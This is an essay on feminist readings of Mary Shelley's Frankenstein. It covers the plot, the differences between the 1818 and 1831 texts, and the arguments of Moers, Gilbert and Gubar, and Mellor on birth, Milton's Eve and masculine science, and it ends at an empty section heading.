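# Feminist Readings of Frankenstein: Moers, Gilbert and Gubar, and Mellor on Masculine Science

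## The novel, its author and its critics before 1974

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus* is an English novel about a student, Victor Frankenstein, who builds a living being out of dead matter and flees from it in fear. The London firm of Lackington published it anonymously in three volumes in 1818. Mary Shelley was twenty and had begun it at eighteen. Critics long treated the book as a by-product of the circle around her husband, the poet Percy Shelley, and his friend Lord Byron.

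Between 1974 and 1988 feminist critics overturned that judgement. Ellen Moers read the novel as a story about what follows a birth. Sandra Gilbert and Susan Gubar read it as a woman's answer to *Paradise Lost*, John Milton's 1667 epic about the fall of Satan and of Adam and Eve. Anne K. Mellor read it as a critique of scientific attempts to dominate nature. Their arguments rely on particular scenes, differences between two editions and the dates of the author's life, little of which someone would know from the films alone.

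### The story

Shelley nests the stories of three narrators. Robert Walton, an English explorer, writes letters to his sister Margaret. Victor tells Walton his life story, and in the middle of it the being he made tells his own. Shelley never names this being, so critics call it "the creature" or "the monster".

Walton is twenty-eight and sailing for the North Pole. He hopes to find a northern sea passage and the secret of magnetism, and he complains to Margaret that he has no friend. Ice closes round the ship. The crew see a huge figure drive a dog sledge northward, and the next morning they take a half-frozen man off a drifting floe. The man is Victor, who is chasing the figure on the sledge.

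Victor grew up in Geneva with his cousin Elizabeth, whom his mother chose as his future wife when they were children. At thirteen he discovered old books of magic and alchemy. When he was seventeen, Elizabeth caught scarlet fever. His mother entered her sickroom too soon and caught it, and she joined the two cousins' hands before she died. He then left for the university of Ingolstadt, in Bavaria, where a lecture by the chemist Waldman decided his future. Waldman told the students that modern chemists promise very little yet have performed miracles. He said they enter nature's recesses and show "how she works in her hiding places".

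After two years of study, Victor began to investigate where life comes from. He found the answer after days and nights among corpses, but he refuses to tell it to Walton. He decided to make a human being, eight feet tall because small parts slowed him down. He put it together in a room at the top of the house, which he calls "my workshop of filthy creation", using what he had gathered from charnel houses, the dissecting room and the slaughterhouse. He imagined a new species blessing him as its source and owing him more gratitude than any child owes a father. He says he "pursued nature to her hiding places", using Waldman's phrase. He stopped writing home and did not notice the summer.

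In the novel, Victor is alone when he brings the creature to life, at one o'clock on a rainy November night, with his candle nearly burnt out. James Whale's 1931 film added the thunderstorm and the laboratory assistant. The creature opens a "dull yellow eye" and breathes. Victor had chosen its features for their beauty, but now, full of "breathless horror and disgust", he runs to his bedroom and eventually sleeps. He dreams that he meets Elizabeth in the street and kisses her, but her lips turn the colour of death and he finds himself holding his mother's corpse, with worms crawling in the shroud. He wakes to find the creature holding up the bed curtain. It mutters, grins and stretches out a hand. Victor runs again and spends the rest of the night in the courtyard. The next day, when he finds his rooms empty, he claps his hands for joy.

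Nearly two years later, someone strangles Victor's young brother William, and a court has the family's servant Justine executed for the murder. Victor guesses that the creature killed William but keeps quiet. Then, on a glacier above Chamonix, the creature approaches him and speaks eloquently and at length.

The creature describes waking with his senses in confusion, learning about fire, and running from villagers who stoned him. He hid in a hovel against the back wall of a cottage and watched the family inside through a chink: a blind old man named De Lacey, his son Felix and his daughter Agatha, exiles from France. He stole their food until he saw they were going hungry, then cut firewood for them at night. Safie, a Turkish merchant's daughter, arrived to join Felix. Her mother, a Christian Arab whom the Turks had enslaved, had taught her to want learning and independence. Felix taught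 Safie French, and the creature, listening through the wall, learned it faster than she did. He also heard about property and rank, and about fathers and mothers and infants, and wondered where his own relations were.

The creature found a bag in the wood containing Plutarch's *Lives*, Goethe's *Sorrows of Werter* and *Paradise Lost*. He took Milton's poem for "a true history" and compared himself with its characters. Like Adam, he had no link to any other being, but Adam had a creator who looked after him. Satan seemed a closer match because he too envied the happiness of others, but even Satan had companions. The creature also found Victor's journal of the four months before his creation in a pocket of the clothes he had taken from Victor's rooms, and learned from it what his maker thought of him. He later went in to the blind man, who received him kindly until Felix came home and beat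 him. The family fled, and the creature burned down their cottage. On the road he pulled a drowning girl from a river, and the man with her shot him. Near Geneva he came upon William, killed him, and planted the evidence on Justine.

The creature asks Victor to make him a female of his own kind and promises to leave Europe with her for good. Victor consents, and sets up a laboratory on a bare island in Orkney. When the second body is half made, he begins to fear what she might do. She may be worse than the first. She has promised nothing, and might refuse "a compact made before her creation". The two may loathe each other, or they may have children, and then "a race of devils" could threaten mankind. He looks up, sees the creature at the window, and tears the body to pieces. The creature leaves him with the threat "I shall be with you on your wedding-night." When Victor goes back for his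 instruments, he feels almost as if he had mangled a living person, and he sinks the remains at sea in a basket of stones.

The creature kills Victor's friend Clerval next. Victor still marries Elizabeth, believing that he himself is the target. On the wedding night, at an inn at Evian, he sends her to the bedroom alone while he searches the passages. He hears a scream, finds her dead, thrown across the bed, and soon afterwards sees the creature grinning at the window. His father dies within days. Victor hunts the creature north as far as Walton's ship and dies aboard it, after the sailors have forced Walton to turn for home. Before his death, Victor tells Walton to avoid ambition but then adds that "another may succeed". He reviews his own conduct and does not find it "blameable". Walton finds the creature grieving over the body. The creature says that he will burn himself at the top of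 the world, and drifts off on a raft of ice.

### Two texts, and two hands

Many readers of the novel have never read the 1818 text, which Lackington printed. In 1831 Henry Colburn and Richard Bentley published a new edition of Shelley's *Frankenstein or, The Modern Prometheus* in their Standard Novels series, with the words "revised, corrected" on the title page. Romantic Circles, an academic website on the period, lists the major editions up to 1996 and treats all those after the first two as based on the 1831 text unless it notes otherwise. Some recent editors have returned to the 1818 text, including Guston, Finn and Robert in *Frankenstein*, their edition for scientists and engineers.

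In her *Author's Introduction* (1831), Mary Shelley describes her changes to the novel as "principally those of style" and says that she left the story alone. This is not quite accurate. In the 1818 text Elizabeth is the daughter of Victor's aunt, so he marries his first cousin. In the 1831 text she is an unrelated, golden-haired foundling whom Victor's parents take from a poor household in Italy. Victor also talks much more about fate, and remembers Waldman's lecture as destiny speaking to ruin him. An annotator on Hypothesis, a service for commenting on web pages, argues that the revisions make the creature more monstrous, and sees an early sign of this in the word "un-human", which Mary Shelley wrote into a copy of the first edition. One adjective is thin evidence for so large a change, and the changes to Elizabeth and to Victor's sense of fate are much easier to see.

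The introduction is also the main source for how the book began. In the summer of 1816, rain kept Byron, his physician John Polidori, Percy Shelley and Mary indoors near Geneva, and Byron proposed that they each write a ghost story. Every morning the others asked Mary whether she had thought of one, and she had to say no. One night she listened to Byron and Percy Shelley discuss whether anyone could ever discover the principle of life. They talked about galvanism, the use of electricity to make dead muscle move, and about a rumour that Erasmus Darwin, the physician and poet, had brought a piece of vermicelli to life. In bed afterwards, awake but with her eyes shut, she saw a "pale student of unhallowed arts" kneeling beside the thing he had made. When it stirred, he fled, hoping that it would die if he left it alone, and later woke to find it at his bed curtains. She began to write the next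 day, starting with the "dreary night of November" that opens the awakening scene.

If Mary Shelley's memory is right, the maker's flight was part of the idea from the first night, while the nightmare about Elizabeth and the dead mother came later. But she was writing fifteen years afterwards, and the 1818 preface mentions only a "casual conversation". She ends her 1831 introduction by bidding "my hideous progeny go forth and prosper". The scholarly note *my hideous progeny* points out that she has by then used "hideous" four times, sometimes for the creature and sometimes for her own idea, and that here she applies it to both.

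Mary Shelley says that her husband, Percy, urged her to expand a short tale into a long one, but that she did not owe him "the suggestion of one incident". As far as she could recall, however, he wrote the entire preface. A critic who quotes its praise of "the amiableness of domestic affection" as her stated purpose is therefore quoting Percy.

Percy Shelley contributed more to the manuscript than Mary Shelley acknowledged. Charles Robinson, who edited it, estimated that Percy wrote between 4,000 and 5,000 of its 72,000 words, or about 6 to 7 percent, according to an annotator on Hypothesis (2019). Much of this was stylistic polish, and Percy favored longer, more Latinate words than she did. Scholars also credit him with some new material, such as Elizabeth's remarks on how well republican Geneva treats its servants, and with the wording of the novel's ending. Walton loses sight of the creature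 in the draft, while in the published version the creature is "lost in darkness and distance". These contributions are real, but they fall far short of making Percy the author, as some early reviewers supposed he was.

### Mary Shelley's life to 1819

- August 1797: Mary is born to Mary Wollstonecraft, author of *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, and the philosopher William Godwin. Her mother dies eleven days later of puerperal fever, which Hoeveler (2004), in *Frankenstein, Feminism, and Literary Theory*, traces to a placenta that she could not expel.
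- July 1814: at sixteen, and already pregnant, she runs away with Percy Shelley, who has a pregnant wife, Harriet.
- February 1815: she gives birth to a premature daughter, who dies in March without a name. On 19 March she writes in her journal of a dream that the baby had only been cold, and lived when they rubbed it before the fire.
- January 1816: her son William is born.
- June 1816: she begins *Frankenstein*.
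- October 1816: her half-sister, Fanny Imlay, kills herself.
- December 1816: Harriet Shelley, pregnant again, drowns herself. Mary and Percy marry before the month is out.
- May 1817: she finishes the novel, pregnant for the third time.
- September 1817: her daughter Clara is born.
- January 1818: Lackington publishes *Frankenstein*.

After publication:

- September 1818: Clara dies in Venice.
- June 1819: William dies in Rome, aged three.
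- November 1819: her son Percy Florence is born, the only one of these children who will grow up.

The order of the deaths in Mary Shelley's family matters for any biographical argument about the novel. She had lost one baby when she wrote it. Her children Clara and William died later, so their deaths cannot have shaped the 1818 text. The murdered boy in the story is also named William, but her son was alive and well at the time. The two deaths could have shaped the revisions of 1831, as could Percy's drowning in 1822. In her 1831 introduction, Shelley calls the book the offspring of happy days, "when death and grief were but words". This is very hard to believe, since she had already lost a baby, and it is a reason for caution about the rest of her account.

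### Praz and Bloom

For much of the twentieth century, scholars explained the novel by the company its author kept. Mario Praz, the Italian critic who wrote *The Romantic Agony*, held that Mary Shelley only provided "a passive reflection" of the wild fantasies in the air about her. She had lent this view some support in 1831, when she described herself as "a devout but nearly silent listener" to Byron and Percy Shelley. But it explains too little, because the men heard the same conversation and produced no such novel. By her account, the two poets soon gave up their ghost stories, and Polidori did not know what to do with the skull-headed lady in his.

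Harold Bloom, an American critic of Romantic poetry, had a higher opinion of the book. In a 1965 essay, which Rose (1995) quotes at length in *Custody Battles*, he called it a "strong, flawed novel", often clumsy in its narrative and characters, but important for its vivid version of "the Romantic mythology of the self". He compared it with William Blake's *Book of Urizen*, Byron's *Manfred* and Percy Shelley's *Prometheus Unbound*, which was published two years after the novel. He argued that because the novel lacked the sophistication of these works, it was a unique introduction to the world of the Romantics. This is odd praise, since it values the novel for being simpler than the poems it introduces. Bloom's argument in the passage does not depend on the author's being a woman or a mother. The essay reached many students as the afterword to the Signet paperback.

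Rose doubts that anyone could have published a reading centred on reproduction much before the mid-1970s, because childbearing first had to become a political question for many women, and enough of those women had to find university posts. The feminist literary criticism they developed there aimed to read women's books in the light of women's experience and to find themes and images that recur across women writers' work. According to Hoeveler, American feminist critics also looked for forgotten women writers and tried to show that women had a continuous literary tradition of their own.

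## Moers on birth, and Gilbert and Gubar on Milton's Eve

Ellen Moers published her reading of *Frankenstein* in The New York Review of Books on 21 March 1974, and revised it for her book *Literary Women* two years later. It appeared in the first of two articles on what she called Female Gothic. She used the term for whatever women writers have done in the Gothic, which she defined as fiction whose one purpose is to scare readers physically, by chilling the blood and making the hair stand on end. Hoeveler defines Female Gothic more narrowly, as a genre centred on a young woman who is both "persecuted victim and courageous heroine". Moers's article uses those words to describe Ann Radcliffe's novels. *Frankenstein* has no such heroine, so it fits Moers's definition but not Hoeveler's. Moers thinks that perhaps no other work by a woman gains so much from attention to its author's sex, because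 the novel is "a birth myth" and Mary Shelley was a mother.

### The birth myth

Moers begins with the company Victor ought to keep. Romantic and Gothic literature is full of overreachers, men who break through human limits and suffer for it: Faust, the Wandering Jew, Byron's heroes. Their typical punishment is to live for ever. Victor, by contrast, "defies mortality not by living forever, but by giving birth". (As a boy he did have the older ambition, and dreamed of making man "invulnerable to any but a violent death", but the experiment he carries out is a different one.)

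Moers finds the book "most feminine" in what follows the birth, when the maker recoils from his creature and flees. She reckons that roughly two of its three volumes deal with the punishment of maker and creature for "deficient infant care". Fear and depression after a birth are common, she points out, but novelists had mostly written about the joy. In Thackeray's *Vanity Fair* the widowed Amelia recovers her will to live when her son is born, though Thackeray had seen his own wife become depressed and hostile after their first child and suicidal after the last. Very few important women writers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had children, so few could correct this picture from experience. The first realistic descriptions of labour came from men such as Tolstoy and Zola. Moers opened the 1976 version with a passage from Dr Spock's childcare manual on how disappointing a newborn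 looks to a parent who has never seen one: waxy, red, lumpy, perhaps a little jaundiced.

Mary Shelley became a mother very young. Moers could think of no other important woman writer up to Shelley's time who began writing for publication while learning to be a mother at such an age. Like Shelley, Harriet Beecher Stowe and Elizabeth Gaskell lost babies, but they were about twice her age and respectably married to ministers. Shelley was unmarried, her father had broken with her, and her mother had died from giving birth to her.

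Moers's main evidence is Mary Shelley's journal, which is chilly and mostly about books. After "Find my baby dead," Shelley adds only "A miserable day." On 19 March 1815 she records a dream of the baby being revived by the fire. "Awake and find no baby," the entry continues. "I think about the little thing all day." In March 1817, two months before she finished the novel, she told the writer Leigh Hunt in a letter that she had again dreamed of the dead being alive. Moers sets the 1815 entry beside Victor's hope that he might "renew life where death had apparently devoted the body to corruption".

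The dream in Mary Shelley's journal, in which the parents warm their dead child back to life, is moving and connects grief with the novel's wish to reanimate the dead, but it is not evidence of the revulsion against a newborn that Moers's reading needs. Victor runs away from a living creature. In his own dream, on the night it awakens, the journal's dream is reversed, and a living woman turns into a corpse in his arms. Even Victor's sentence about renewing life fits the journal less well when quoted in full, because he interrupts it to say that he has so far found this impossible, a parenthesis that Moers leaves out.

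Moers half concedes this. Mary Shelley, she writes, "loved and cherished her babies as long as they lived". Moers would presumably answer that dread and guilt are normal after a birth, even in mothers who love their children. That may well be true, but then almost any mother could have had those feelings, and Mary Shelley's particular life no longer explains the novel. The chronology is also a problem, because Moers says that Mary Shelley lost most of her babies soon after they were born, but only the first had died when she wrote the novel.

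The evidence inside the novel is better. The creature is a giant adult who goes through infancy and adolescence without a parent, and Moers notices how many damaged families surround him. Justine's mother hated her, for example, and Walton and his sister are orphans. One of Moers's examples needs correcting, because the "abandoned orphan girl" whom Victor loves is the Elizabeth of the 1831 edition, which Moers was quoting. In the 1818 edition, Elizabeth is his cousin.

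Margaret Homans raised a related objection in 1986. In words that Rose quotes, she found the birth reading "unduly influenced by the superimpositions of the introduction", meaning the 1831 introduction, which has the most explicit evidence for treating the creature and the book as a child. The objection is partly fair. The phrase "my hideous progeny" dates from 1831, and Mellor points out in *Hideous Progeny* that comparing a book to a baby was hardly original, since Plato had said that men write books to gain the immortality that women gain by having children. But the 1818 text also supports reading the creature as an abandoned child. In it, Victor expects a father's gratitude, and the creature demands what a creator owes and finally calls himself "an abortion". Without the introduction, most of the evidence for the book as a baby is lost, which weakens Gilbert and Gubar's reading more than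 Moers's.

Later critics have often returned to the idea. New Ohio Review's *Mary Shelley’s Frankenstein* (2023) argues that the birth myth was "hiding in plain sight", and that readers missed it because Mary Shelley steered them towards a man's point of view by publishing anonymously, dedicating the book to Godwin and using three male narrators. Ruth Franklin, in *Was ‘Frankenstein’ Really About Childbirth?*, began to wonder about pregnancy when she saw a note in which Wollstonecraft called her baby "the animal", a word that Victor also uses for the creature. The coincidence is striking, but one common word is very weak evidence.

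### Milton's Eve

Sandra Gilbert published "Horror's Twin: Mary Shelley's Monstrous Eve" in 1978. A year later it became a chapter of *The Madwoman in the Attic*, her study of nineteenth-century women writers with Susan Gubar. Gilbert and Gubar agree with Moers that *Frankenstein* is in some way a woman's book, but complain that she neglects how literary it is. They have a point, since the title page quotes Adam's reproach to his maker, and Mary Shelley's contact with *Paradise Lost* is much easier to document than her feelings about babies. Mandy Green writes in *‘Two Great Sexes Animate the World’* that Percy gave Mary a copy in June 1815. She read it that year and again the next, and for a week in November 1816 he read it aloud in the evenings while she was working on the novel.

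In *Milton's Bogey*, the chapter just before the one on *Frankenstein*, Gilbert and Gubar list the resemblances between Eve and Satan that a young woman would have found in *Paradise Lost*. God makes Eve second, out of Adam's rib. She falls for the same reason as Satan, because she resents her place and wants to be "as Gods", while Adam falls because he loves her. Adam then calls her a serpent. Her punishment is pain in childbirth, and almost the only mother she can look to in the poem is Sin, Satan's daughter, who is a woman to the waist and a snake below, and whose young crawl back into her womb to feed. Gilbert and Gubar admit that Milton never explicitly equates Eve with Satan, and they call the parallels "shadowy messages", but they think women brought up on the poem felt them. They call *Frankenstein* a "despairingly acquiescent" misreading of Milton, using Harold Bloom's word for the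 way a strong writer distorts a predecessor's work. In their reading, Eve and Sin seem to be missing from the story but have become the creature.

Gilbert and Gubar next turn to Mary Shelley's life, especially her reading. She could know her dead mother only through books and what other people said. In passages that Hoeveler quotes, they suggest that books became her "surrogate parents", and they coin the word "bibliogenesis" for the fantasy of coming into the world by reading. The creature similarly learns what he is from a bag of books and his maker's journal.

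Victor, meanwhile, takes the roles of several of Milton's characters. He is Adam in Geneva, with a happy home and a companion already chosen for him. Ambition makes him Satan, and after the court condemns Justine he says that he "bore a hell within me", much as Satan does in the poem. Critics had already noticed these two roles, and Gilbert and Gubar added Eve. Like her, Victor is curious about what he should leave alone, and once he has the knowledge he brings forth offspring in misery, which in Milton is the woman's punishment. Late in the novel he says that "the apple was already eaten".

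The creature is the odder and more important Eve. Like her, he has a maker but no mother, and he enters a world already arranged around someone else. He has no name. People judge him by his body, as Adam judges Eve when he worries that her fine outside conceals something "inward less exact". Gilbert and Gubar describe the whole story, in a passage Rose quotes, as a woman's fall into "a hell of sexuality, silence, and filthy materiality". The missing mother and the suspect body are good parallels. Namelessness fits women under their fathers' and husbands' names better than it fits Eve, who has a name and, in Milton, names the flowers. "Silence" fits the creature poorly, since he is the most eloquent speaker in the novel.

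Gilbert and Gubar (1979) use the term "anxiety of authorship" in another chapter, *Infection in the Sentence*, which takes up Bloom's "anxiety of influence". Bloom's young poet fears that his great predecessors have left him nothing to do, and fights them as a son fights his father. A woman who has learned to think of authors as fathers cannot join that fight, and has what Gilbert and Gubar, as quoted by Rose, call a "radical fear that she cannot create". In *The Madwoman in the Attic*, they argue that such writers put their anger into mad or monstrous characters who are their doubles, and they see Mary Shelley as divided between the "censorious scientist and his enraged, childish monster". On this reading, Victor in his attic is a woman artist producing a deformed book.

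Barbara Johnson, in *My Monster/My Self*, found more parallels of this sort. In the 1831 introduction Mary Shelley says that her idea "broke in upon me" as swift as light, and in the novel Victor says that a sudden light "broke in upon me" when he discovered the secret of life. Homans's objection is strong here, because Mary Shelley wrote the introduction while she was revising the novel and may have been borrowing Victor's words for herself. If so, the parallel tells us little about where Victor came from.

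Mary Shelley is also an awkward case for Gilbert and Gubar's theory. Johnson grants that Wollstonecraft's daughter had no conscious reason to think writing improper for a woman, and Percy was urging her to write. In *Sexual/Textual Politics*, Toril Moi (1985) asks how women managed to write at all if patriarchal teaching was as relentless as Gilbert and Gubar claim, and she thinks they avoid the question. Radcliffe's earnings are also hard to reconcile with the theory. A more modest version seems the right one to test against the novel. Carmen Bujdei reports the critic Chris Baldick's view that famous parents and competitive company made Mary Shelley anxious about authorship, and that Victor's daring may be a projection of her own ambition. Having nothing to offer each morning during the ghost-story contest would have been enough to make her anxious, even if she never thought herself a monster.

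### Looking for Eve in the novel

The creature compares himself with Adam and Satan, but never with Eve. In his loneliness he wants somebody to make an Eve for him, and the half-finished female in Orkney looks like a much more obvious candidate for the part. Gilbert and Gubar take Eve's absence as a sign that she is present throughout the novel. In a phrase that Green quotes, "the part of Eve is all the parts". This clever answer makes their reading very hard to refute. It would have been supported if Mary Shelley had named Eve, but it is also supported by her silence and by any resemblance to Eve in Victor or in the being he makes.

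One scene is stronger evidence because it points only to Eve. Soon after her creation, Milton's Eve sees a shape in a lake, not knowing that it is herself. "I started back," she says, and then, pleased, she returns to it. The creature looks into a pool near the De Laceys' cottage and says that he too "started back", unable to believe that the reflection was his. Green discusses the echo at length. Mary Shelley has taken Eve's first experience and turned the pleasure into disgust, which is the kind of rewriting Gilbert and Gubar have in mind. The echo is good evidence that the creature is Eve in that scene, but it doesn't show that Victor is Eve too.

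Green's larger complaint is that Gilbert and Gubar misjudged Milton's Eve. She tends her flowers like a nursery, and she questions the serpent about how it learned to speak, investigating more than Adam ever does. After the Fall, when Adam wishes that God had made a world without women, Eve comes to him in tears and begins the reconciliation. Milton's creation also has a female side, since the earth is a "great mother" whose womb opens and pours out perfectly formed animals. Green concludes that Gilbert and Gubar blame Milton for a degradation of the female that is really Victor's doing. For her the missing Eve is Elizabeth, who might have rescued Victor as Eve rescues Adam if he had confided in her.

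This argument is more persuasive about Milton than about Mary Shelley in 1816. Green takes some of the best parallels between Elizabeth and Eve, including Elizabeth's promise to melt the "stony hearts" of Justine's enemies, from the 1831 text. Readers in 1816 also may not have seen the kinder Eve whom recent scholars have found in the poem. Wollstonecraft had complained in the *Vindication* that Milton wanted "docile blind obedience" from women, but in the same book she approved of Adam's request for a companion who would be his equal. Mary Shelley was reading the *Vindication* in December 1816, halfway through her novel, and could have taken either view of Eve from her mother.

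### A symptom, or a borrowed language

In a 1982 essay that Rose quotes, Mary Jacobus attacked both readings. She wrote that treating the novel as a record of childbirth and depression "reduces the text itself to a monstrous symptom". She thought Gilbert and Gubar did no better, since their reading also comes down to female experience, despite all its discussion of books. This is too harsh on both readings. Moers credits Mary Shelley with a brilliant mind and wide learning, and nobody could connect a difficult pregnancy to Milton's Sin without drawing on a good deal of literature. But Moers also writes that "no outside influence need be sought" to explain the fantasy of the newborn as both destroyer and victim, and Jacobus's criticism of that claim is fair. Jacobus did not offer a full reading of her own.

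Alan Bewell (1988), in *An Issue of Monstrous Desire*, keeps the focus on birth and looks for the novel's source in midwifery manuals. These books told pregnant women how to eat, sleep and exercise, and above all what to look at, because physicians had long believed that a strong image in the mother's mind could mark the child. The surgeon Ambroise Paré repeated the story of a girl as hairy as a bear, whose mother had gazed during conception at a picture of St John in his camel skin. The philosopher Nicolas Malebranche described a young man whose body was broken in the same places as a criminal's, because his mother had watched the execution. So the manuals prescribed clean air and cheerful company, and forbade solitude, shocks and ugly sights.

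Victor breaks nearly every one of these rules. He breathes the air of vaults and slaughterhouses, stares at corpses, hardly sleeps and avoids his friends. He feels loathing and eagerness at once, as pregnant women supposedly did. He puts off "exercise and amusement" until his creation is complete, which Bewell remarks would have been too late. He blames his thinness on "confinement", the ordinary word for the last stage of a pregnancy. Walton, too, takes nine months over his manuscript, from 11 December to 12 September. Bewell concludes that Mary Shelley took a set of rules for controlling wives and applied it to men with overheated imaginations, especially her husband. On this account, she picked up the language of birth from other books and used it on purpose, which is a real answer to Jacobus.

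It is less certain how much of this Mary Shelley knew. Bewell has one excellent link in John Clarke, a physician who wrote a book on managing pregnancy, attended Wollstonecraft after Mary's birth, and arrived five minutes late for the birth of Mary's own first child. Another link is Erasmus Darwin, who held that the father's imagination shaped the child and the mother's did not. But Bewell cites no record of Mary Shelley reading a midwifery manual, and by his own account doctors had largely dropped the theory by the end of the eighteenth century. Victor may also be pale and shut indoors simply because he is a student. Bewell repeats Moers's mistake about dates when he uses Clara's death in 1818 to argue that Percy gave little thought to pregnant women and children.

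Bewell also places Victor's fault in the two years before the creature opens his eyes, whereas Moers places it in the minutes afterwards. A bad pregnancy might account for the creature's face, but he blames his crimes on what came later: "My vices are the children of a forced solitude that I abhor."

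## Mellor's distinction between good and bad science

Anne Mellor thinks that Victor went wrong before he ran away, in the kind of science he chose. She published the argument as an essay in 1987, and a year later it became chapter 5 of her book *Mary Shelley: Her Life, Her Fiction, Her Monsters*. It has four premises:

1. Mary Shelley based Victor's work on the real science of her day.
2. That science was of two kinds. Good science observes nature and describes how it works, as Erasmus Darwin did. Bad science tries to control or change nature, and Mellor's examples are the chemist Humphry Davy and the physiologist Luigi Galvani.
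3. Victor tries to control nature, and Mary Shelley condemns him for it.
4. The wish to control nature is masculine, because the scientists who had it spoke of nature as a woman and of themselves as her masters.

If all four are true, *Frankenstein* criticises a whole way of doing science, and Victor is more than one careless student.

### Davy's lecture and Galvani's frogs

Mellor's evidence is strongest for Davy. In January 1802 he opened a course at the Royal Institution in London with a lecture on what chemistry could do, which he later published. In her journal for 28 October 1816, when she was working on the novel, Mary Shelley recorded reading the "Introduction to Sir H. Davy's Chemistry". Mellor takes this to be the 1802 lecture. The entry could equally refer to the historical introduction to Davy's 1812 textbook, but the lecture is closer to what Waldman says. In the passages Mellor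 quotes (essay annotated by readers on Hypothesis, 2018), Davy claims that the chemist has "powers which may be almost called creative" and can question nature "as a master, active with his own instruments". Waldman similarly credits chemists with "new and almost unlimited powers". A small anachronism in the novel also points to Davy. Victor hears a lecture on potassium and boron as a boy, although Walton dates his letters 17— and Davy did not isolate potassium until 1807.

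Galvani taught anatomy at Bologna. Dickinson College's *Luigi Galvani and “Electric” Romanticism* recounts that he noticed the legs of dead frogs twitching when he applied metals and electric charges to them. In 1791 he attributed this to "animal electricity", which he thought the brain produced and the nerves carried to the muscles. His nephew Giovanni Aldini moved on to larger animals and then to people. In London in January 1803, Aldini wired the corpse of a hanged murderer named Forster to a battery of 240 copper and zinc plates. The jaw quivered and the left eye opened. Aldini thought he might have restored the man to life in better circumstances. Mellor calls this the "scientific prototype" of Victor's experiment, in which the creature's first sign of life is an opening eye. She says people must have discussed it in the Godwin household, where Mary was then five. That is a guess, but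 the experiments stayed famous. Romantic Circles' *galvanism had given token of such things* quotes Byron's joke in *Don Juan* that galvanism "has set some corpses grinning".

The word "galvanism" does not occur in the 1818 text. When lightning destroys an oak, Victor asks his father what lightning is. His father answers "Electricity", builds a small electrical machine and flies a kite to draw the fluid from the clouds. (Mellor credits the kite to Victor.) In 1831 Mary Shelley replaced the father with a visiting man of science, who explains a theory of "electricity and galvanism". She also added an introduction that mentions galvanism as a hint that "a corpse would be re-animated" and describes a "powerful engine" stirring the body. The awakening scene mentions only "instruments of life" and a "spark of being". Mellor cites the 1831 text for the link with galvanism, but then treats it as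 part of the book's original science. Davy is the only secure source for Victor's science in the 1818 text.

This weakens Mellor's argument less than one might expect. Fairclough, in *Frankenstein and Chemistry*, points out that people used "galvanism" for both Aldini's work on corpses and chemistry done with the new electric battery, which Alessandro Volta had invented to refute Galvani. William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle used a battery to split water into hydrogen and oxygen in 1800, and Davy went on to isolate potassium and sodium. Nicholson was a close friend of Godwin, who mentions him 516 times in his diary. Victor says that chemistry was nearly his "sole occupation", and after the awakening the sight of a chemical instrument makes him ill. His equipment is small enough for Clerval to clear out of sight and for Victor to pack later for his journey through Britain, while Davy's great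 battery had 2,000 double plates. Fairclough doubts that Victor needs a battery at all. If she is right, Victor is much more Davy's pupil than Galvani's, but Mellor's argument would still hold because she thinks both men wanted to control nature.

Marilyn Butler's alternative is a more serious challenge to Mellor's distinction. In the introduction to her edition of the 1818 text, Butler argued that the novel "acts out" a public quarrel of 1814 to 1817 between two London surgeons, John Abernethy and William Lawrence. Abernethy held that life was a subtle substance, rather like electricity, added to the body. Lawrence, who was also Percy Shelley's doctor, thought life was simply what an organised body does. Mary Shelley's 1831 introduction fits this reading well, since she says there that Byron and Percy discussed "the nature of the principle of life". On Butler's account, the main fault in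 Victor's science could be that it is mistaken, because he thinks of life as a spark he can put into a corpse. That fault has little to do with whether a scientist observes nature or controls it. Mary Shelley may have drawn on both Davy and the surgeons, but a reader who accepts Butler's source has no particular reason to accept Mellor's two kinds of science.

### Darwin's evolution and Darwin's manure

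Erasmus Darwin, Charles Darwin's grandfather, thought that all life began in the sea and had improved over perhaps millions of ages. He also ranked the ways living things reproduce. The simplest reproduce alone, some plants and insects reproduce both alone and sexually, and the "most perfect orders of animals" reproduce only sexually. Mellor calls his work good science because he observed nature carefully and did not try to alter it.

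Mellor then shows Victor going against Darwin at every step. He tries to create a new species all at once, and he does it without a mate, which Darwin ranked below sexual reproduction. (In her next chapter, Mellor develops this point into the charge of usurpation.) He makes the body big and simple, whereas Darwin thought that nature moves from the simple to the complex. Darwin also attributed most monstrous births to the father's imagination, and Victor is feverish throughout his work on the creature. These parallels are neat, but Mellor has no journal entry to support them, whereas she has one for Davy. Her evidence is that Godwin and Percy Shelley knew Darwin's books, two of which Percy ordered in December 1812.

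A bigger difficulty is that Darwin also intervened in nature a good deal. His *Phytologia* (1800), a book about growing better crops, has more than 25,000 words on manure. It proposes that every ten or twenty years people should dig out the soil of burial grounds, rich with decayed bodies, and spread it on the fields. Mellor sees this proposal as respect for the cycle of life, yet she complains that Victor breaks the cycle when he takes bones from graveyards. This is the weakest point in the chapter, because Darwin wanted to disturb far more graves than Victor did and to put their contents to practical use.

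Darwin's name also appears in Frankenstein in ways that are awkward for Mellor's argument. Percy's 1818 preface opens by saying that Dr Darwin thought the event behind the story "not of impossible occurrence". The 1831 edition links him to a story about a piece of vermicelli that began to move. Mary Shelley adds that she is reporting only what people said he had done, and Mellor treats the story as probably fictional. Still, readers of either edition would have first met Darwin as an authority on bringing matter to life. His real opinions were not far from the rumour, since he believed that microscopic animals arise spontaneously wherever there is warmth, moisture and rotting matter. Mellor could fairly reply that Darwin left this process to happen without intervening.

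Davy does not fit neatly into Mellor's distinction either. In the 1802 lecture he criticised chemists who studied living bodies. He said they should have lifted nature's veil slowly, but had "vainly and presumptuously attempted to tear it asunder". Mellor makes almost the same complaint about Victor. She acknowledges Davy's warning, but argues that Mary Shelley took it further and doubted whether mastery of nature did only good, even in ordinary chemistry. Her example of Davy's complacency is his praise of gunpowder for making war "less personal, and less barbarous". The example is a good one, but it also shows that one man could hold both attitudes in one lecture, which makes the distinction between observing and controlling easier to apply to individual statements than to scientists.

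### Fevers and storms

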